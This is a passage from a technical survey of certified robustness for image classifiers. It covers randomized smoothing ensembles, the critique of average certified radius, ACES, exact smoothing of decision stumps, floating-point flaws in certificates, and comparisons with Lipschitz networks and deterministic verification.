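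The gains are larger than the variation between random seeds. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 Gaussian networks of 20 layers and evaluated them at σ = 0.25, singly and in ten groups of five. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy averaged 43.7% for single networks (standard deviation 0.9 points) and 51.0% for the groups (0.8 points). Most of the benefit came from the first few networks, with ACR rising from 0.434 for one network to 0.500 for five and 0.517 for 50.

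An ensemble of ten networks also needs ten times the computation per noisy copy, so the fair comparison gives a single network ten times as many copies. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, using a million copies raised the single network's ACR only from 0.535 to 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. The single network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 stayed at 42.2%.

### SWEEN, the earlier ensemble method

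*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) smoothed ensembles two years before the ICLR paper. Its method, SWEEN, learns a weight for each network so that poor ones count for less. It relies on the fact that smoothing a weighted average of networks gives the same result as averaging the smoothed networks with the same weights. To save computation, SWEEN runs the networks in order of weight and stops once the running average is clear enough. With six networks at σ = 0.5, stopping early cut the number of network runs per image from about 600,000 to 350,000 and lowered the ACR from 0.680 to 0.672.

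SWEEN mostly combined networks of different depths, but Liu and colleagues also tried eight 110-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds. At σ = 0.5, the single networks had an average ACR of 0.568, and the ensemble had an ACR of 0.691, with gains at every certifiable radius tested. The main empirical effect was therefore known before the ETH paper, which added an explanation based on variance and more rigorous methods for saving computation.

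Horváth and colleagues did not compare their numbers with SWEEN's. They argued that the SWEEN work does not account for sampling confidence or multiple testing, and so measures robustness on average without certifying individual inputs. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' statement that they certified all results with Cohen's algorithms, using 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. Learned weights brought no benefit in the ETH experiments. An ensemble of ten Gaussian networks at σ = 0.25 reached an ACR of 0.538 with learned weights and 0.541 with equal weights.

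### The critique of average certified radius

With Consistency training, the single network almost matched the ensemble's ACR at equal compute: using a million copies raised its ACR from 0.708 to 0.752, compared with the ensemble's 0.756. But its certified accuracy did not change at any tested radius up to 0.75, and rose by at most 1.4 percentage points at larger radii up to 1.75. The ensemble's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 4.2 points higher. Nearly all of the single network's ACR increase came from images whose votes were almost unanimous. With 100,000 copies, the sample size had capped their certified radius at 1.91, and the larger sample raised that cap.

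Sun and colleagues examined such effects in a 2025 critique co-written by Müller and Vechev, two of the ensemble paper's four authors. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the model and claimed a new state of the art. Seven of the ten, including the ensemble paper, based the claim on ACR without an improvement at every radius.

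Their theorem concerns a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It is always right on images of that class, and its certified radius there is the largest that the number of samples allows, which grows without limit as samples are added. If the class makes up a tenth of the test set, the ACR is a tenth of that radius. ACR is therefore flawed in principle, because enough samples will raise it above any target. In practice, nobody could inflate a real result this way, since on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.19 with 100,000 samples and would need more than 10^52 to reach 0.76.

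The uneven weighting of inputs matters more in practice. Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1, so with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p_A below one half contributes nothing to the ACR, so raising its p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect.

The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on the number of samples. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input, on a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1:

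| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Two of the gaps are tiny, but beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always leads, and at 100,000 copies it leads by about 1.91 to 1.26. Certified accuracy shows the difference clearly, because the constant classifier is right on half the inputs at every radius it can certify, while the other classifier is right on all of them up to a radius of about 1.26.

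To find out whether this bias had affected research, Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce years of progress in ACR by concentrating on easy images. They changed Gaussian training in three ways. Partway through training (after 70 of 150 passes over the data at σ = 0.5), they discarded the images with p_A below 0.4, about a fifth of the training set. They then showed the network the remaining images in proportion to their estimated radius, so that images with larger radii appeared more often. Finally, they used an attack to search for noise of the same length as the sampled noise that would make the network misclassify an image, so that it could learn even from images it nearly always classifies correctly.

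On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this method reached an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.562 for Gaussian training and 0.757 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method in the comparison. Natural accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. The adversarial noise contributed more to this drop than discarding hard images did, since the noise alone lowered natural accuracy to 63.4%, while discarding alone lowered it to 68.4%.

The higher ACR did reflect more robustness at larger radii. Certified accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.6% at radius 0.5 and from 9.4% to 29.0% at radius 1.5, but fell at radii 0 and 0.25. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. They object to relying on a single number that doesn't show the losses, and give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns certain difficult faces.

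### Which ensemble results survive

Most of the ensemble gains also appear in certified accuracy. The Gaussian and Consistency ensembles beat their single networks at every radius they can certify, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and on ImageNet at σ = 1.0. Their natural accuracy is also higher, so unlike the criticised training methods, they don't gain large radii by doing worse on hard images. The evidence for the SmoothAdv ensembles is weaker, because their ACR is higher but their certified accuracy at small radii is lower.

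The claim to a new state of the art is less well supported. The Consistency ensemble has the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, but it is the best ensemble at only one of the eight radii tested, 0.75. The Gaussian ensemble leads at smaller radii and the SmoothAdv ensemble at larger ones, although some of these leads are only one or two images. Which ensemble to use therefore depends on the size of the perturbations expected, which the ACR ranking does not show.

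### What to report instead

When everyone certifies with the same n and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. This is useful to someone who knows which radius matters and can choose σ for it. Researchers in deterministic verification already report results this way.

If the number of samples varies, they propose publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 samples per image. Anyone can then calculate the certified accuracy for a different number of samples without running the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. With their own CIFAR-10 model, 31.6% of images reach that value, so this is the expected certified accuracy. The distribution of p_A can also be calculated from published accuracy curves.

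One model counts as better than another only if it has a larger share of images above each threshold from 0.5 to 1. This rule leaves many pairs of models unranked. At σ = 0.5 and thresholds below 0.75, the model with the record ACR is the worst of the seven compared.

Later papers have only partly adopted the critique of average certified radius. In the lab's next smoothing paper, on the dual method, Sun and colleagues report their main results as certified accuracy at each radius. The critique had also encouraged work on variable noise levels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still analyses average certified radius as a main quantity alongside certified accuracy. In *RRISE* (2026), Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues judge their faster certification method mainly by certified accuracy. They separately check images near a decision boundary, where a small error in p_A determines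 whether an image is certified.

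## Mixed and exact smoothing, and the trade-off with deterministic verification

Smoothing lowers natural accuracy because the base classifier has to recognise noisy images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, a smoothed network classified 57.2% of unperturbed images correctly, while a larger ordinary network reached 83.4%. In *Robust and Accurate* (2022), Horváth, Müller and colleagues combined these two networks in a system called ACES, which uses a selector to choose between them for each image. ACES adapts ACE, an architecture the lab published in 2021 for deterministic certificates.

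### ACES: a smoothed classifier beside an accurate one

The selector measures the base classifier's confidence on each noisy copy by the entropy of its class probabilities. The entropy is near zero if one class has almost all of the probability, and higher if several classes are plausible. A noisy copy counts as a vote for the smoothed classifier if its entropy is at most a threshold θ, and for the accurate network otherwise, and the selector follows the majority. Horváth and colleagues found this rule more effective than a separately trained selection network, although for ACE the trained network was more effective.

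ACES runs CERTIFY on the selector's votes as well as the smoothed classifier's, because a certificate for the classifier alone would not cover the combined system. Suppose the classifier's answer is safe up to a radius of 1.2, but a perturbation of length 0.7 makes the selector switch to the accurate network, which is unprotected. The same perturbation may then change the final answer. As in the later dual method, the certified radius is the smaller of the two radii, 0.7 in this example, and each test is allowed an error of α/2.

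If the selector clearly prefers the accurate network, ACES returns that network's class with a radius of zero. If the selector's vote is too close to call, ACES answers only when both classifiers agree, and otherwise abstains. The results on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 were:

| Threshold θ | Sent to the smoothed classifier | Natural accuracy | Certified at r = 0.5 | Certified at r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
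| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

At θ = 0.1, ACES keeps two thirds of the certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and loses only 3.4 points of natural accuracy. This works because the selector mostly picks images that the smoothed classifier can certify. The selector's choice was provably stable at radius 1.0 for 31.8% of images, and on 28.2% the smoothed classifier was also correct and certified at that radius.

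An attacker can change the answers for the remaining 55% of images as easily as if smoothing had never been applied, so the natural accuracy of 80.0% is a poor guide to behaviour under attack. ACES also never certifies more images than the smoothed classifier alone. Its benefits are that the operator can choose how much robustness to give up, even after training, and that each answer comes with a radius showing whether it has a guarantee.

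### DRS: smoothing decision stumps exactly

Certificates from CERTIFY can be false because the algorithm only estimates p_A. For one family of models the lab found a way to compute it exactly. A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold and returns one of two scores. An ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and chooses between two classes according to whether the average exceeds 0.5. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, introduced DRS, which smooths such ensembles without drawing samples:

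1. Group the stumps by feature. Stumps that use the same feature add up to a step function of that feature.
2. Compute the probability of each step. The noise follows a normal curve, so the probability that a noisy feature lands between two thresholds is the difference between two values of Φ.
3. Combine the features one at a time, keeping track of the probability of every possible total score. The noise on one feature is independent of the noise on the others, so the probabilities simply multiply.
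4. Add up the probabilities of all totals that give the majority class. The sum is p_A, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Step 3 uses dynamic programming, which builds a large calculation from stored smaller results. The time needed to list every combination of steps would grow exponentially with the number of features. DRS avoids this by rounding the scores to a grid, typically of 100 values, when it builds the model. Many combinations then have the same total, and the algorithm stores only one probability for each total. The result is exact for the rounded model.

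Take three stumps on different features, each of which votes for the right class with probability 0.9 under noise. The calculation runs as follows:

| Right votes | After one stump | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.027 |
| 2 | – | 0.81 | 0.243 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.729 |

At least two votes are right with probability 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972, which gives a radius of 1.91σ. CERTIFY would typically return about 1.89σ with 100,000 samples, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly here. With 21 such stumps, however, the majority is wrong only about 1.4 times in a million. The exact radius is then 4.7σ, but CERTIFY can never return more than 3.8σ with 100,000 samples.

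For distinguishing handwritten ones from fives, Horváth and colleagues measured a 33% higher ACR with DRS than with randomized smoothing using 100,000 samples. The gain comes from removing the limit that sampling puts on the certified radius, so it mainly reflects images whose votes were almost unanimous. DRS took less than a millisecond per image.

DRS also outperformed an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which bounds the worst effect of a perturbation on the stump ensemble itself. For telling twos from sixes, DRS raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8 from 23.0% to 89.6%, and natural accuracy from 86.3% to 96.3%. On a breast cancer data set, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.7 from 60.6% to 82.5%. Part of the improvement comes from fitting each stump to the exact distribution of the noisy data. On the breast cancer data, this gave a certified accuracy of 86.1% at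 radius 0.5, compared with 75.2% for stumps fitted to randomly drawn noisy copies.

Medical and financial records often contain categorical features, such as occupation, that Gaussian noise does not suit. DRS handles these by worst-case analysis. It calculates how far each categorical feature could shift the total score, takes the largest shifts for as many features as the attacker may change, and moves the distribution of totals by their sum. On the Adult data set, certified accuracy averaged over the classes was 63.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 when the attacker could not change any categorical features. It fell to 47.4% when the attacker could also change one, and to 29.3% with two. A model that ignored the categorical features reached 27.4%.

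The method does not carry over to deep networks. A neuron in the first layer mixes many pixels, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to these mixtures. The neurons' values under noise therefore depend on one another, so their probabilities cannot be multiplied feature by feature. Even a decision tree with several splits combines features, and DRS cannot handle arbitrary ensembles of such trees.

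### What each certificate guarantees

For neural networks, a user has to choose between sampling and a deterministic method. Verifiers such as DeepPoly bound the outputs of a trained network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews another approach, which is to build networks with a known limit on their sensitivity. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves its list of class scores by more than that distance. If the highest score leads the second by m, no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the predicted class, so a lead of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5.

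Smoothing uses the same principle. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input distance, and Brau and colleagues derive Cohen's radius from this bound. But smoothing has to estimate the probabilities from many runs, whereas a Lipschitz network computes its scores in one.

| | Randomized smoothing | Verifiers such as DeepPoly | Lipschitz networks |
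|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The smoothed classifier | The network itself | The network itself |
| Error from sampling | At most α per input | None | None |
| Norm where it is strongest | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Model size | Any | Mostly small networks | Up to 1–2 billion parameters |
| Training | The base classifier must cope with noise | Usually special training for tight bounds | Special layers and a loss that rewards large leads |
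| Cost of a certified prediction | Often 10,000 to 100,000 runs | A bound computation that grows with the network | One run |
| Abstention | When the vote is too close | None, but the proof may fail | None, but the radius may be tiny |

Anyone who relies on a smoothing certificate has to use the smoothed classifier, which takes many runs of the network even for a prediction alone. A deterministic certificate covers the network as people normally run it.

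Setting α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates in 10,000 on average, and these can occur together. To save time, an operator can draw one set of noise and reuse it for every image. Each certificate remains valid at level α, but an unlucky draw can then produce false certificates for many images at once.

The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may change all of them a little. Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a ball in the ℓ2 norm, where changing all d values by ε gives a length of ε√d. A radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, therefore allows each value to change by 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps. On a standard ImageNet input of 150,528 values, the same radius allows two thirds of a step. Deterministic verifiers bound each value separately and avoid this factor of √d, but they struggle with networks large enough for ImageNet. The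 results for rotations were similar. DeepG was ahead on small images at small angles, and smoothing could handle larger ones.

### Rounding errors

Cohen's theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding alone can produce false certificates. It starts from a base classifier that subtracts a number a from the input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the input. This is always true in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it depends on which digits rounding has removed. Adding noise to a leaves a pattern in the last digits that makes the input pass the check, whereas adding noise to another number often does not.

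With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, practically every noisy copy of a passed, and Voráček and Hein computed a certified radius of 1.26 from 100,000 samples. At the input 0, which is 0.82 away, 46% of the noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier changed its answer well inside the certified radius. More samples would not help, because the theorem depends on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, and rounding can remove almost all of that overlap.

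Voráček and Hein used the same trick on images. They constructed a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could hide such a component in a network to pass a safety test on known images.

The fix is to round the noisy image to whole brightness steps before the network sees it. The algorithm draws these rounded values directly, using exactly calculated probabilities and random integers, so no uncontrolled digits remain. If the operator reuses the noise across images, certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. Certified accuracy on ordinary networks stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the ordinary procedure's, a difference of at most two of the 500 test images. The ordinary procedure therefore seems accurate for networks not built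 to exploit it, but only the corrected version guarantees this.

Deterministic certificates can fail for similar reasons. Voráček and Hein consider these problems easier to fix, because a verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds, as DeepPoly does. But implementations may still contain mistakes. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the code of one Lipschitz method to obtain certificates for 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius where attacks succeeded. A common technique for estimating a layer's sensitivity approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the sensitivity and makes the certified radius too large.

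### Uneven accuracy across classes

More noise can also hurt some classes much more than others. Suppose class A occupies an interval of width 1 on a line, and class B everything outside it. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of the interval's midpoint fall inside the interval 68% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns class A there. With σ = 1, only 38% fall inside, and since the midpoint is the best case for class A, the smoothed classifier never returns it.

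*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proved that bounded regions shrink in this way and measured the effect on CIFAR-10. As σ increased from 0.12 to 1.0, the mean certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.07. Accuracy fell from 93% to 73% on the best class, but from 68% to 21% on the worst. Cats were among the worst-affected classes. Training on noisy images helps overall, but the paper shows that it does not necessarily prevent the shrinking. Neither certified accuracy nor ACR reveals the imbalance, because both average over all classes.

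### Gaussian noise in deterministic training

The lab has also used Gaussian noise to train networks for deterministic verification. Such training usually minimises an upper bound on the network's worst loss over all allowed perturbations. Researchers found that, surprisingly, tighter bounds gave worse networks. The crudest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, worked best.

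Part of the reason is that tight bounds can jump. When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, DeepPoly uses whichever of two lower bounds on the output fits better, and a tiny change to a weight can switch the choice. For the neuron ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, the lower bound is 1 when w is just below zero and almost 0 when it is just above. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not reflect such a jump.

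*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over many slightly altered versions of the network, made by adding Gaussian noise to its weights, and proves that the averaged loss has no jumps. In an illustrative comparison, smoothing raised the share of inputs certified from 90.0% to 91.9% for training with DeepPoly, but lowered it from 91.2% to 90.5% for IBP. The noise level must be chosen carefully. On one small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a misleading minimum from the loss, but a standard deviation of 0.0005 also removed the minimum that training was supposed to find.

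The noise plays no part after training. A deterministic verifier certifies the finished network, so these certificates have no sampling error.

### Cheaper and larger certificates in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing no longer requires a classifier trained on noisy images. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Together they form a base classifier, so Cohen's theorem still applies, but every copy must also pass through the diffusion model.

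*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that such base classifiers, like those trained on noise, tend to change slowly around an input. It derives a larger certified radius for base classifiers with a known Lipschitz bound. This makes smoothing depend more on the network's design, because the simplest Lipschitz bounds are too large to be useful for typical deep networks. Voráček and Hein put them between 10^30 and 10^130.

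The paper also makes the Bonferroni correction less conservative when CERTIFY uses a separate bound for each class. It keeps the two leading classes separate and merges most of the others into one group. With three groups, each test gets α/3 instead of the α/1,000 it would get if α were divided among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid running the network many times. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, they run it once, approximate its response to noise with a linear function, and draw samples from a simple distribution fitted to this approximation. Their method, LBS, took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and was up to 494 times faster on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer.

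But LBS does not provide the guarantee that Cohen's theorem does. Its confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is accurate only for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

For a network trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 with LBS and 8.4% with ordinary smoothing at the same noise level. Ordinary smoothing counts the network's actual votes, so the 85.4% must be for a different smoothed classifier. Another method in their comparison also uses the actual votes, but stops sampling once the evidence is strong enough. It took 1.2 seconds and kept nearly the same certified accuracy as CERTIFY.

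Proxy certificates give a weaker guarantee than ordinary smoothing but need less computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a method that approves an answer using one noisy run and a confidence threshold set on a small collection of unlabelled images. The threshold limits how often, on average over future inputs, the method approves an answer that an attacker has changed. With this limit at 5%, the method approved answers for 56.1% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. It needed 51 runs per image, including 50 to choose the class, while ordinary smoothing needed 2,000.

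The 5% limits only the average error rate across inputs, whereas α in CERTIFY bounds the error probability for every input. A proxy certificate could therefore fail repeatedly on one rare type of image and still meet the target. The 5% limit also holds only if future inputs, before any attack, resemble the calibration images.

Deterministic certification has reached much larger models. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained LipNeXt networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and keeps them orthogonal during training with at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. It combines neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some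 of the features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that shifting, with or without a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances.

A certificate from such a network takes one run and has no sampling error, so smoothing is no longer the only option for ImageNet. Smoothing clearly outperformed an earlier generation of Lipschitz networks. At radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 56.1% for a smoothed network and 35.0% for a Lipschitz network from 2023, although the architectures differ. Smoothing also works with models that cannot be redesigned, including those available only through an online interface. Lipschitz networks must be built with special layers, and the attention layers of standard transformers have no Lipschitz bound. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a Lipschitz transformer at radii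 comparable to those of convolutional networks.
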